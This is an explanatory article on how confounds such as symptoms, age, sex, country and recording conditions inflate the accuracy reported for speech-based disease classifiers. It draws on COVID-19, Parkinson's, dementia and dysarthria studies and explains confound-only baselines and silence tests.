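*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) includes a causal diagram for the UK recordings. In this simplified version, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

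```
infection ────────────────→ enrolment ←──────────── age, sex
    │                           ↑                      │
    ├───────→ symptoms ─────────┘                      │
    │             │                                    │
    │             └─────────→ audio ←──────────────────┘
    │                           ↑
    └──→ acoustic trace ────────┘
```

The "acoustic trace" is any audible effect of infection other than the symptoms people notice themselves. The dataset contains only people who enrolled, and several arrows point to enrolment, which makes it what statisticians call a collider. Selecting people by a collider usually creates an association between the traits that lead to it, as with infection and age in the invented town. Infection and symptoms are associated anyway, because infection causes symptoms, but selecting by enrolment exaggerates the association.

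In the full UK dataset, 96% of infected and 27% of uninfected participants had symptoms, compared with 65% and 20% in a general population described by Coppock and colleagues. The odds ratio between symptoms and infection is about 70 in the dataset and about 7 in that population. Predicting infection from the presence of symptoms alone has an AUC of 0.85 in the dataset and 0.73 in the population.

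### What matching did to the UK result

By July 2022, Coppock and colleagues had found 93 papers that reported evidence that COVID-19 can be detected from audio, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. Their own dataset had 67,842 people, and 23,514 of them had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory test. Participants read out a sentence about afternoon tea, breathed out sharply and coughed into a phone or computer. The team fixed its analysis plan in advance and trained three kinds of model. The best was a transformer, a type of neural network, applied to recordings of the sentence.

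The transformer reached an AUC of 0.846 when people were divided at random between training and test data. Nobody was in both sets, so identity leakage cannot explain the score. But predicting from the presence of symptoms alone would give almost exactly the same AUC.

To find out what the audio added, the team built a matched test set. They grouped people by recruitment channel, sex and ten-year age band. Members of a group also gave the same answers about cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, asthma and whether they had any symptom at all. The team kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, 907 of each in total, so none of these traits, alone or combined, can predict infection in this set.

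| Test set | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random division | 10,177 | 0.846 |
| Designed to be difficult | 11,121 | 0.800 |
| People who joined later | 30,824 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 |
| Matched, people who joined later | 4,196 | 0.621 |

The first row comes from a model trained on 57,665 people and the other rows come from a model trained on 25,897, so the drop from 0.800 to 0.619 is the fairest measure of the effect of matching. The matched score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.644.

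The second and third rows show the risk of relying on a new or difficult test set. The designed set included first languages, ethnic groups and places absent from the training data, along with extra older infected people and younger uninfected people. Neither this set nor the set of later recruits revealed the problem, because symptoms were still associated with infection in both.

Training on matched data as well made little difference. The AUC was 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the matched later recruits, although this model had only a fifth as much training data. The classifier also did not perform strongly for any particular kind of participant. In 84 of the 88 largest matched groups, the confidence interval included 0.62. Matching left only 1,814 of 11,121 test participants, and smaller studies often cannot lose that large a share of their data.

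### Comparing the audio with a symptoms questionnaire

Coppock and colleagues tested whether audio can replace or improve on asking people a few questions. They assembled a test set that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people and with age and sex balanced. A classifier given only self-reported symptoms and personal details, such as age and smoking, had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model and 0.787 for a classifier that used both kinds of input.

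The pattern was the same on recordings from the Cambridge COVID-19 Sounds study, described below. There, symptoms and personal details gave an AUC of 0.81, while two neural networks that used coughs scored 0.68 and 0.66.

The gain from adding audio, 0.030, is small but too large to be chance. To judge whether it would matter, the team estimated the infections that each test would prevent. Let $\pi$ be the share of people infected, $R$ the number of infections that isolating one infected person prevents, and $\varepsilon$ the cost of isolating anyone, measured in infections. If a negative result has no effect on behaviour, the expected benefit per test is

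$$\pi\,(R-\varepsilon)\times\text{sensitivity} \;-\; (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

In one example, 2% of the population is infected, $R = 1$, and the test is a symptom questionnaire with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80. If isolating one person is counted as doing as much harm as 0.02 infections, a thousand tests have a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 9 infections. If it is counted as 0.2 infections, they do net harm equivalent to 29 infections. Over the range of values the team tried, neither the questionnaire alone nor the questionnaire with audio was always better.

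### What could explain the remaining 0.62

An AUC of 0.62 is still above chance. Infection may have left an acoustic trace, or the infected and uninfected groups may have differed in traits that were not matched. Pigoli and colleagues compared an audio classifier with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that received the participants' details but no audio. With a random division, the regression scored 0.95 and the audio classifier 0.80. On an earlier matched set of 984 infected and 984 uninfected people, the regression scored 0.59 and the audio classifier 0.60, so the participants' details predicted infection about as well as the audio did. The regression probably used details that the matching had left out, such as fever or loss of smell.

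Confounds that nobody documented, such as background noise, are harder to rule out. Coppock and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, they built a deliberately weak classifier, limited to the 14 main ways in which the recordings of uninfected people varied. They chose that limit because it was just enough for such a classifier to tell coughs from laughter. They reasoned that this classifier should be too crude to detect a subtle trace of infection, so the people it classified correctly probably had some confound in their recordings. When they removed those people from the matched test set, the transformer's balanced accuracy fell to 0.51, about chance. But removing the people one classifier gets right lowers the score of any other classifier that uses similar evidence, whether that evidence is a confound or a genuine trace of infection.

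The second method replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. A classifier that depended on a trace unique to COVID-19 should then do no better than chance. The AUC of a simpler model fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Coppock and colleagues interpreted the remaining 0.05 above chance as a sign of unmeasured confounds, but it could also come from uninfected people with another illness that affects the voice in a similar way. The team calls the results of both methods inconclusive.

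The study shows that an AUC of 0.846 on these recordings is no evidence of an acoustic trace, since it falls to 0.62 once symptoms, age, sex and recruitment channel are balanced. COVID-19 may still change the voice. If infection causes a sore throat that changes the voice, that change is a real effect of the infection, but matching on sore throat removes it. The 0.62 therefore estimates what audio adds to the matched traits. Coppock and colleagues wanted this narrower estimate because symptoms are easier to collect with a questionnaire than with a microphone. Audio might still help with people who cannot or will not report their symptoms accurately.

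### Datasets biased on purpose

In the UK data, age, symptoms and recruitment channel varied together, so their separate effects are hard to see. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) introduced one bias at a time. Their app had collected coughs, breathing and a read sentence from volunteers who reported their own test results. They built a controlled dataset from 2,478 English speakers, with similar ages and sexes in the infected and uninfected groups and no speaker in both training and test data. A neural network that combined the three sounds reached an AUC of 0.71 on 100 infected and 100 uninfected people. For each bias, the team then rebuilt the training and test data and retrained the same network.

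| Data | Test speakers | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | All | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random split of recordings | All | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| | Also in training data | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| | New | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Uninfected people 85% female | All | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| | Women | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| | Men | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Uninfected people all over 39 | All | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
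| | Aged 16–39 | – | 0.75 | – |
| | Aged 40–49 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| | Aged 50–59 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| | Aged 60 or over | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Uninfected people all aged 16–39 | All | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| | Aged 16–39 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| | Aged 40 or over | – | 0.63 | – |
| Italian speakers mostly infected | All | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| | English speakers | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| | Italian speakers | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

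A dash means that the group had no uninfected people. The random split raised the score only for speakers who were also in the training data. For new speakers, the AUC was 0.70, almost the same as in the controlled experiment. Participants supplied only about 1.5 recordings each, so even a little overlap can inflate a result.

When most uninfected people were women, the model missed 77% of the recordings from infected women. Yet the overall AUC rose to 0.75, higher than for women or men alone. The overall AUC can be higher because it also includes comparisons between men and women, and the model tended to give men higher scores. Based on the published figures, an infected man scored higher than an uninfected woman in at least 80% of such pairs. An overall AUC above that of every subgroup is a useful warning sign, and it also appears in the first age experiment.

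The second age experiment differed in that its overall AUC of 0.65 was lower than the controlled model's, even though all the uninfected people were young and many infected people were not. The model still detected infection more often in people aged 40 or over than in younger people, so it had probably learned something about age. A modest score therefore does not prove that the groups were balanced. Some of the subgroups are also very small. For example, the sensitivity of 0.25 for people aged 60 or over in the first age experiment was calculated from eight recordings from four people.

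Even the controlled dataset was not balanced for symptoms, with 84% of infected participants reporting them, compared with 49% of uninfected participants. The controlled model wrongly flagged 44% of recordings from uninfected people with symptoms, but only 15% of recordings from uninfected people without them. Han and colleagues found an AUC of 0.66 among people with symptoms and 0.75 among people without, but the group without symptoms included just 18 recordings from infected people.

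### Why language affected the voice recordings most

In the language experiment, 48 of the 100 infected people in the test data were Italian speakers, compared with only 2 of the 100 uninfected people. The model labelled nearly every Italian speaker as infected and missed three quarters of the recordings from infected English speakers. Its specificity of zero for Italian speakers is based on only two people, but its low sensitivity for English speakers is based on 52. Testing each type of sound separately shows which sounds allowed the model to distinguish the languages.

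| Sound | AUC, controlled data | AUC, biased data | Sensitivity, English speakers | Sensitivity, Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentence | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Cough | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Breathing | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The bias improved results only for the read sentence, probably because a sentence contains the vowels, consonants and rhythm of a language, or at least a foreign accent, while a cough contains no words. The model still detected infection somewhat more often in Italian coughs than in English ones. That could be due to chance or to another difference between the groups, such as their phones or how ill they were.

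Recording coughs or a held vowel may therefore limit the use of language as a shortcut, but it does not remove other confounds. In the UK study, a transformer that used three coughs had an AUC of 0.809 with a random split and 0.577 on the matched test set.

### Sex and emotion labels

In emotion datasets, labels can correlate with sex even when the numbers of women and men are equal, because some emotions may be more common in the women's recordings and others in the men's. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, studied this imbalance with 96 models, using 16 speech representations on each of six corpora. For each emotion, they compared the difference between women and men in how often the label occurred in the training data with the difference in how well the model recognised the emotion (F1).

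The two differences tended to be correlated, with most correlations above 0.6 in the four acted corpora and a range of 0.22 to 0.62 in two corpora of podcast speech. The choice of pretrained model had much less influence. Overall scores were only slightly higher for women, but there were large gaps between women and men for single emotions. In a Mandarin podcast corpus, F1 was about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech.

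These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is calculated across only a few emotions, four in one corpus. Because F1 depends on prevalence, the same imbalance in the test data could produce such gaps by itself.

A later experiment avoids the second problem. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) varied the sex ratio within each emotion in the training data from 1:1 to 1:40 and left the test data unchanged. In MSP-Podcast, a large English corpus, they made anger, disgust, happiness and neutral speech mostly male, and sadness, fear, surprise and contempt mostly female. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell and the difference in sensitivity between men and women widened. This agrees with the earlier finding and is better evidence that the imbalance causes the gap.

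At a ratio of 1:20, the training data contained 235 disgusted clips from men and only 11 from women. A model might fail to recognise disgust in women because it has learned that disgusted speakers are men, or because it had too few examples, so such a failure does not prove that the models used sex as a shortcut.

The overall number of men and women may matter too. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025), a model trained mostly on men's speech scored 45.8 for women and 50.4 for men on one test set, and 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on another. The scores are based on average recall. The paper suggests that the training data contributed to the gap, but the model was not retrained on balanced data to check this.

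## Measuring what age, sex and country predict without any speech

A confound-only baseline is a classifier trained on speakers' ages and countries alone, with no audio, and scored on the same test speakers as the speech model. It measures how much a classifier could gain from differences in age and country between cases and controls, whereas a table shows only that the differences exist. If the baseline does as well as the speech model, the speech model's score is no evidence that it has detected the illness.

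### Building the baseline

The comparison is fair only if the two classifiers differ in nothing but their inputs.

1. List each speaker once, with the label and the age, sex, country and any other detail that might be a confound. Leave people with missing details out of both evaluations.
2. Divide the speakers into parts, called folds, and use the same folds for both classifiers. Hold out each fold in turn and train on the others, so that every speaker gets a score from a model trained on other people.
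3. Reduce the speech model's output to one score per person, for example by averaging over that person's recordings.
4. Compute the same metric for both classifiers on the same people.
5. Test the difference with a paired method.

The test has to be paired because both AUCs come from the same people and tend to rise and fall together, which two separate confidence intervals don't account for. DeLong's test, the usual choice, computes the share of controls that each classifier ranks below each case, and the share of cases it ranks above each control. It then estimates the uncertainty of the difference in AUC from how these shares vary together. A paired bootstrap, which is slower but simpler, draws cases and controls at random with replacement, computes both AUCs on the same draw and records the difference. After many draws (20,000 in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*), the middle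 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

Testing whether speech improves on a prediction from age requires resampling the people. Krongauz, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *HPP-Voice*, recorded Hebrew speakers counting aloud for 30 seconds and tried to detect sleep apnoea in the men. Age alone had an AUC of 0.57, and the best of 14 speech embeddings, combined with age, reached 0.64. They tested the gain by repeating the training with 20 random seeds. Every run used the same men, so the test can show that the gain did not depend on a lucky split of the data, but not that it would recur in other men.

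A baseline that is too simple can make a speech model look better than it is. In the COPD data, the 30 patients were aged 56 to 81 and the 37 controls 28 to 88. Ranking people by age puts the patient above the control in 752 of the 1,110 patient-control pairs, an AUC of 0.677. Ranking them by how close their age is to 78 does so in 800 pairs, an AUC of 0.721. A logistic regression on age can learn only the first rule, but decision trees can learn the second.

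Cross-validation can also push a weak baseline below chance. Among COPD patients and controls of the same age, raw age had an AUC of 0.510, but a cross-validated logistic regression on age and sex had an AUC of 0.434. Leaving people out of the training data shifts the model's predictions slightly away from their labels, and when age and sex contain almost no information, little else affects the AUC. Raw age needs no training, so its AUC is worth computing as well.

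Age and sex are easy to collect, so the baseline can be trained on data from people who were never recorded. *Spoken Language Biomarkers for Detecting Cognitive Impairment* (2017) describes one baseline trained on the 92 people with recordings and transcripts and another on 6,258 people who had taken neuropsychological tests.

### Age against a speech model

Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, ran this comparison on the public Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, which covers 833 people from five clinics in the United States and Canada. They compared 106 people with Parkinson's disease, and separately 73 people with dementia, with essentially the same 148 controls. Their speech model was an audio spectrogram transformer with 86.4 million parameters, pretrained on general audio and fine-tuned on eight speaking tasks, from holding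 a vowel to retelling a story. The baseline was a logistic regression.

The Parkinson's patients had a mean age of 72.3 and the controls 44.8. Age alone predicted Parkinson's disease with an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.843 for the speech model. The dementia patients had a mean age of 74.9, and age alone predicted dementia with an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.895 for the speech model. Sex contributed almost nothing. For Parkinson's disease, sex alone had an AUC of 0.543, and age and sex together had 0.869.

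Neither difference between age and speech is statistically significant (P = 0.36 and P = 0.75), but this does not prove that the two are equally good. For Parkinson's disease, the 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 0.088 for age to an advantage of 0.032 for speech, so a large advantage for speech is unlikely. The speech model also had some help, because the team stopped its training at the point where it did best on the held-out fold and then reported its score on that fold. The second result adds little to the first because both use the same controls.

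Purkayastha and colleagues report that students at a summer school, with no experience of voice research, noticed the imbalance within hours.

### Estimating the baseline from published ages

Many papers give the mean and standard deviation of age in each group but no baseline. A reader can estimate one. The AUC of age is the probability that a randomly chosen case is older than a randomly chosen control. If ages follow a normal distribution in both groups, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the difference between the two ages is also normal. Its mean is $\mu_1-\mu_0$ and its variance is $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2$, so

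$$\text{AUC}_\text{age} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For Parkinson's disease in the Bridge2AI data,

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{72.3-44.8}{\sqrt{8.7^2+19.3^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.30) \approx 0.90$$

The table compares the formula with the AUCs that researchers obtained from the actual ages.

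| Data | Cases, mean age (SD) | Controls, mean age (SD) | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, everyone | 72.3 (8.7) | 44.8 (19.3) | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Parkinson's, aged 55–85 | 73.0 (7.1) | 68.9 (7.2) | 0.66 | 0.655 |
| Parkinson's, aged 60–80 | 71.4 (5.8) | 70.0 (6.5) | 0.56 | 0.568 |
| Dementia, everyone | 74.9 (7.6) | 44.7 (19.3) | 0.93 | 0.905 |
| COPD | 72.7 (6.3) | 64.7 (14.4) | 0.70 | 0.677 |

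The formula gives a slightly high figure for the full group because the controls' ages are not normally distributed. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put about 27 of the 147 Parkinson's controls between 60 and 80, but 45 were in that range. More controls are therefore close to the patients' age than the formula assumes, and the control is older in more of the patient-control pairs. Cross-validation may lower the observed figure a little further. In the group aged 60 to 80, the formula and the observed figure differ by less than 0.01, which is very small compared with the width of the confidence interval (0.458 to 0.667).

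The formula can also be far too low, because it considers only the rule that older people are cases. Suppose the Parkinson's patients and controls had the same mean age but kept their different spreads. The formula would give 0.50. But patients would cluster near the mean and controls would not, so a classifier could rank people by their distance from it. With normal distributions, that rule has an AUC of

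$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{19.3}{8.7} \approx 0.73$$

Two groups with equal mean ages can still be easy to tell apart by age.

### What remained after narrowing the age range

Purkayastha and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the speech model's score was unrelated to age. A dash means they give no figure.

| Parkinson's test speakers | Cases | Controls | Age alone | Speech model |
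|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 106 | 147 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Aged 55–85 | 102 | 49 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| Aged 60–80 | 84 | 45 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| Aged 60–80, models retrained | 84 | 45 | 0.555 | 0.798 |
| United States only | 44 | 147 | – | 0.779 |
| United States, aged 60–80 | 39 | 45 | – | 0.726 |
| United States, aged 60–80, matched pairs | 28 | 28 | 0.504 | 0.760 |

Among people aged 60 to 80, age was nearly useless as a predictor, but the speech model still reached an AUC of 0.787. The paired difference was 0.225, with a confidence interval of 0.089 to 0.361. Because that model had learned from data with a large age gap, the team also trained a new one from scratch on the 129 people in this age range, and it scored 0.798. The two scores are this close partly by luck, since the AUC ranged from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five folds.

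The fall from 0.843 to 0.787, which Purkayastha and colleagues attribute to age, is only a rough measure of age's effect. Restricting the age range also removes the youngest and oldest patients, and those who remain may be easier or harder to recognise for other reasons.

A bigger problem is country. All 62 Canadians in the Parkinson's comparison were patients, and every control was American. The audit does not include a country-only baseline, but the counts are enough to calculate one. The rule "Canadians are cases" ranks each Canadian patient above every control and ties each American patient with every control, so its AUC is

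$$\frac{62}{106} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{44}{106} \approx 0.79$$

Among people aged 60 to 80, 45 of the 84 patients were Canadian, and country alone has an AUC of 0.77, almost as high as the speech model's 0.787. Narrowing the age range had removed age as a confound but left country.

Among Americans in this age range, the speech model's AUC was 0.726. Purkayastha and colleagues consider this their least confounded estimate. They give no confidence interval, but a standard approximation for 39 cases and 45 controls gives roughly 0.62 to 0.84. The American recordings came from several clinics, which the public data do not identify, so differences between clinics could still account for part of the score.

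In the last analysis, the team paired American patients with controls of similar age and sex, using a propensity score (the probability of being a patient given those two traits). The speech model reached 0.760 on the 28 pairs, and its advantage over age was 0.256, with a confidence interval of 0.038 to 0.475. The matched people are a subset of the 84 in the row above and were scored by the same model, so this is not an independent confirmation. Only the retrained model avoided learning from the age gap, and its data still included the Canadians.

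Another result in the audit shows how much an AUC can depend on things other than the voice. The team applied the trained models to an earlier release of the dataset, which stored the audio in 201 frequency bands instead of 60, and the AUC fell to 0.618. They attribute the fall to the processing, but the comparison group was also different. It held 381 people without Parkinson's disease, although the later and larger release has only 148 controls. Most of the 381 must have had some other label, probably another illness, and telling one illness from another may be harder than telling illness from health.

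By contrast, using every speaking task instead of the selected eight raised the AUC to 0.942. Purkayastha and colleagues suspect that people's age and diagnosis influenced which tasks they completed. The model averages its scores across each person's tasks, so a different mix of tasks can shift a person's overall score. A baseline given only the list of completed tasks would test this suspicion directly.

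### Why the dementia result cannot be interpreted

The dementia figures are similar to those for Parkinson's disease. Among people aged 60 to 80, the speech model had an AUC of 0.809, significantly higher than the 0.598 for age alone (P = 0.008). But 70 of the 73 dementia patients were Canadian and all the controls were American, so country alone separates these patients from the controls with an AUC of 0.98.

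Almost every comparison between a patient and a control is therefore also a comparison between a Canadian and an American recording, which may differ in accent, microphone and room as well as in health. Few patients can be compared with controls from the same country, because only two of the American patients were between 60 and 80. Pairing them with the 45 controls gives 90 of the 2,250 pairs, and all 90 rely on the same two patients' voices.

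The speech model scored 0.809, well below 0.98, so it did not identify the country perfectly. Its score could come from partly recognising the country, from signs of dementia, or from both, and no analysis of these recordings can separate the two. A larger model or more training would not solve this, because the pairs being compared would be the same. Separating the two would require recordings of Canadian controls or of more American patients.

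An overall AUC can hide this kind of problem, as it did with sex in the deliberately biased COVID-19 data. The Parkinson's result for ages 60 to 80 can be split by country using the published counts. The model scored American patients above the controls in 72.6% of pairs. For the overall figure to be 78.7%, it must have scored Canadian patients above the controls in about 84%. The Canadian patients may have been more ill, or the model may have responded to something about the Canadian recordings.

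Goria, Polle and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Confounding Biases*, identify such aggregate metrics as a cause of overestimated accuracy. They present a simple benchmark model to assess how much an aggregate score overstates performance when traits such as age, sex and accent differ between the groups, and demonstrate it on example speech-health datasets. Like a confound-only baseline, the model is meant to give the reader something other than 0.5 to compare a score with.

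### How often studies run the comparison

Purkayastha and colleagues surveyed 13 published studies of Parkinson's disease and voice. Seven reported the age distributions of both cases and controls. None tested a baseline that used only the speakers' details, such as age and sex, and none reported results for a restricted age range. The team selected studies it considered representative, so these proportions are only a rough guide to the field.

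Rahman and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.753 on 726 people who completed a speech task online. The patients had a mean age of 65.9 and the controls 58.0, even with people under 50 excluded. Assuming a standard deviation of about ten years in each group, the formula gives an AUC of 0.71 for age alone.

In *Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Voice* (2023), Brenner, van Alen and colleagues examined selection bias in mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease whose participants are unbalanced in age and sex.

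*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* reports models trained on patients and controls in Aachen and tested on 39 people in Oldenburg. A model using age, sex and years of education had an AUC of 0.672, and one using speech had an AUC of 0.633. After the researchers corrected the speech features for age and education, the speech AUC was 0.588, with a confidence interval of 0.433 to 0.742. With so few people, none of these figures is distinguishable from the others, but there is no sign that speech did better than age, sex and education.

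Age can be a weak predictor, even of a disease of old age. In *Study of blood linear RNA nominates CD55 and DLD as early-stage biomarkers*, a study of blood tests for Parkinson's disease, age and sex together had an AUC of only 0.584, compared with 0.869 in the Bridge2AI data. The disease is the same, so the difference must come mainly from who took part. Because a baseline from one dataset is a poor guide to the baseline in another, each study needs its own.

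### When age is a legitimate predictor

Age is a real risk factor for dementia, so a screening tool has good reason to use it. *External validation of four dementia prediction models* tested the models on older residents of Rotterdam and found that age accounted for most of their ability to predict dementia, while the other risk factors added little.

The objection is right about age but does not rescue the speech model's score. Let $D$ be the disease, $a$ the person's age and $s$ the speech. Bayes' theorem gives

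$$\frac{P(D \mid s,a)}{P(\text{not } D \mid s,a)} = \frac{P(D \mid a)}{P(\text{not } D \mid a)} \times \frac{P(s \mid D,a)}{P(s \mid \text{not } D,a)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of disease at that age. Population statistics can supply it, but a study that recruits patients in their seventies and controls in their forties cannot, because the recruitment determined the ages. The second factor compares the speech of ill and healthy people of the same age. This is what a recording contributes and what a speech study needs to measure.

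In the Bridge2AI data, averaging the speech model's probabilities with those of the age-and-sex baseline raised the AUC for Parkinson's disease to 0.924. That is 0.049 higher than age alone, so the speech scores probably contained information that age did not. *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature*, a paper on a blood test for tuberculosis, explains that a combined score can perform well even if the test is poor, provided that the other predictor is good. Only the gain of 0.049, not the AUC of 0.924, can therefore count in favour of speech, and Purkayastha and colleagues give no confidence interval for that gain.

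The size of the gain is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how well age already predicts the disease. Suppose that speech and age give independent evidence within each group, and that both scores are normally distributed with equal spread in cases and controls. Then

$$\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_\text{both})\right]^2 = \left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_\text{age})\right]^2 + \left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_\text{speech})\right]^2$$

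To raise the AUC from 0.875 to 0.924, speech would need an AUC of about 0.80 on its own. Among people aged 60 to 80, where age alone reaches only 0.568, the same speech evidence would raise the AUC to about 0.81, a gain of 0.24. The assumptions are rough, but the example shows that a fairly useful test can add only 0.05 to the AUC, and that a gain measured in one group does not apply to another.

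Country could also explain part of the combined score of 0.924. The baseline received only age and sex, so a model that recognised Canadian recordings would improve on it without detecting any disease. The score is therefore evidence that speech adds to age in this dataset, but much weaker evidence that the improvement comes from signs of Parkinson's disease. A fairer test would also give the baseline each speaker's country, or use only Americans.

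Other studies measure the gain from speech more directly, by adding it to a model that already has the other predictors, as the COVID-19 researchers did with their symptom questionnaire. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, a study of cognitive impairment, starts with a questionnaire, adds age, gender, race and education, and then adds five measures of speech. Because speech is added last, its measured gain includes only the improvement over the earlier predictors.

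*Developing and testing AI-based voice biomarker models to detect cognitive impairment*, a study of Japanese adults without dementia, is more encouraging than the audit. A model using age, sex and voice had an AUC of 0.88, significantly higher than one using only age and sex. Adding education raised the AUC to 0.89. Shuffling the voice features among participants lowered it to 0.65, while shuffling age lowered it to 0.77. These drops do not measure the separate contributions of voice and age, because voice features also carry information about age. For people under 75, the model using age, sex and voice had an AUC of only 0.70.

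If a tool uses age, it seems better to add it after training the speech model. In the COPD study, models that received age during training did worse on people of the same age than otherwise identical models trained without it. When a model can use age to reduce its errors, learning the weaker signs in the voice reduces them less.

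## Testing whether the recording conditions give the label away

In the Bridge2AI data, a speaker's country may also have indicated which room and microphone were used. Few datasets document such recording conditions, so a baseline built from speakers' details cannot measure how well those conditions predict the label. Training a classifier on the parts of each recording where the participant is not speaking tests this more directly.

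### How a session leaves traces in the audio

| Session feature | How it can differ between groups | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Patients use a clinic's headset, controls use their phones | Spectrum, shimmer, measures of noise in the voice |
| Room | A hospital ward against a quiet office | Background noise, reverberation |
| Gain | Staff turn up the level for weak voices | Loudness of both voice and background |
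| File length | Someone trims one group's files | Averages and spreads computed over the file |
| Silence | Some files start well before the participant speaks | Share of the file without voice |
| Interviewer and prompt | Patients get extra questions | A second voice, and different words |

Recording equipment can affect voice measurements as much as a voice disorder does. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of a voice with its noise, and is lower in breathy voices. In *Low-cost contact microphones for bedside voice assessment*, using an accelerometer as the microphone raised this ratio about as much as breathy voice lowered it (regression coefficients of 0.30 and −0.29). Cepstral peak prominence, a standard measure of hoarseness and breathiness, also varies with the equipment. *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* reports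 that phones and tablets gave higher values than a reference microphone when recording through a headset, and lower values when using their built-in microphones.

Balancing age and sex can create a difference in recording conditions. *Comparator Loss* (Webber, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from an online service that builds synthetic voices for people who expect to lose their own. Some of these people already had impaired speech. To find enough healthy speakers of the right age and sex, the team added volunteers recorded under more controlled conditions. This gave the healthy group a larger share of controlled recordings than the patient groups, and the team warns that its model may partly have learned this difference.

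### How the silence test works

1. Separate each participant's speech from everything else, using a transcript with timestamps or a voice activity detector, a program that marks where someone is speaking.
2. Take the same amount of non-speech audio from every recording.
3. Train the same kind of classifier on the non-speech audio, on the first second of each recording and on full recordings, with the same speaker-independent split.
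4. Shuffle the diagnoses among speakers and repeat, to find out what scores chance alone produces.

Taking equal amounts of audio from the pauses in each recording prevents the classifier from using their total length. But if the pieces are joined together, the classifier can still tell how many pauses there were from the number of joins. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's recordings, processes the pieces separately to avoid artificial breaks in the sound.

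If the non-speech audio predicts the diagnosis better than chance, something in it is correlated with the label. That may be the sound of the room, but it may also be a sign of the illness or speech that the detector missed.

### Dysarthria and Alzheimer's disease from silence

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, applied the test to two collections of recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a disorder in which damage to the nervous system impairs the control of speech. UA-Speech has 15 patients and 13 controls, and they used 7 patients and 7 controls from TORGO. They held out one speaker at a time for testing. The table shows the percentage of speakers classified correctly by four of their seven methods.

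| Method | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the spectrum with a support vector machine | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Convolutional network | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Autoencoder-based network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

Slurred speech should be easier to detect while the patient is speaking, so these results suggest that the classifiers were detecting differences in recording conditions. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the background, averaged 3.7 decibels for controls and −7.6 for patients in UA-Speech. In TORGO the averages were 2.1 and −4.0. Part of the advantage of non-speech may come from the amount of data, since UA-Speech contains more than twice as much non-speech as speech per person.

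Schu and colleagues suggest that frozen wav2vec 2.0 is less sensitive to noise because its training data were noisy. But it also did little better than chance on speech, so it may not have learned the task.

Two years later, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for Alzheimer's research, in which participants describe a picture of a kitchen scene. Their paper, *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on one recording per person and reached an accuracy of 97.2% with the original audio, 90.3% with only the participant's speech and 98.9% with only the silences.

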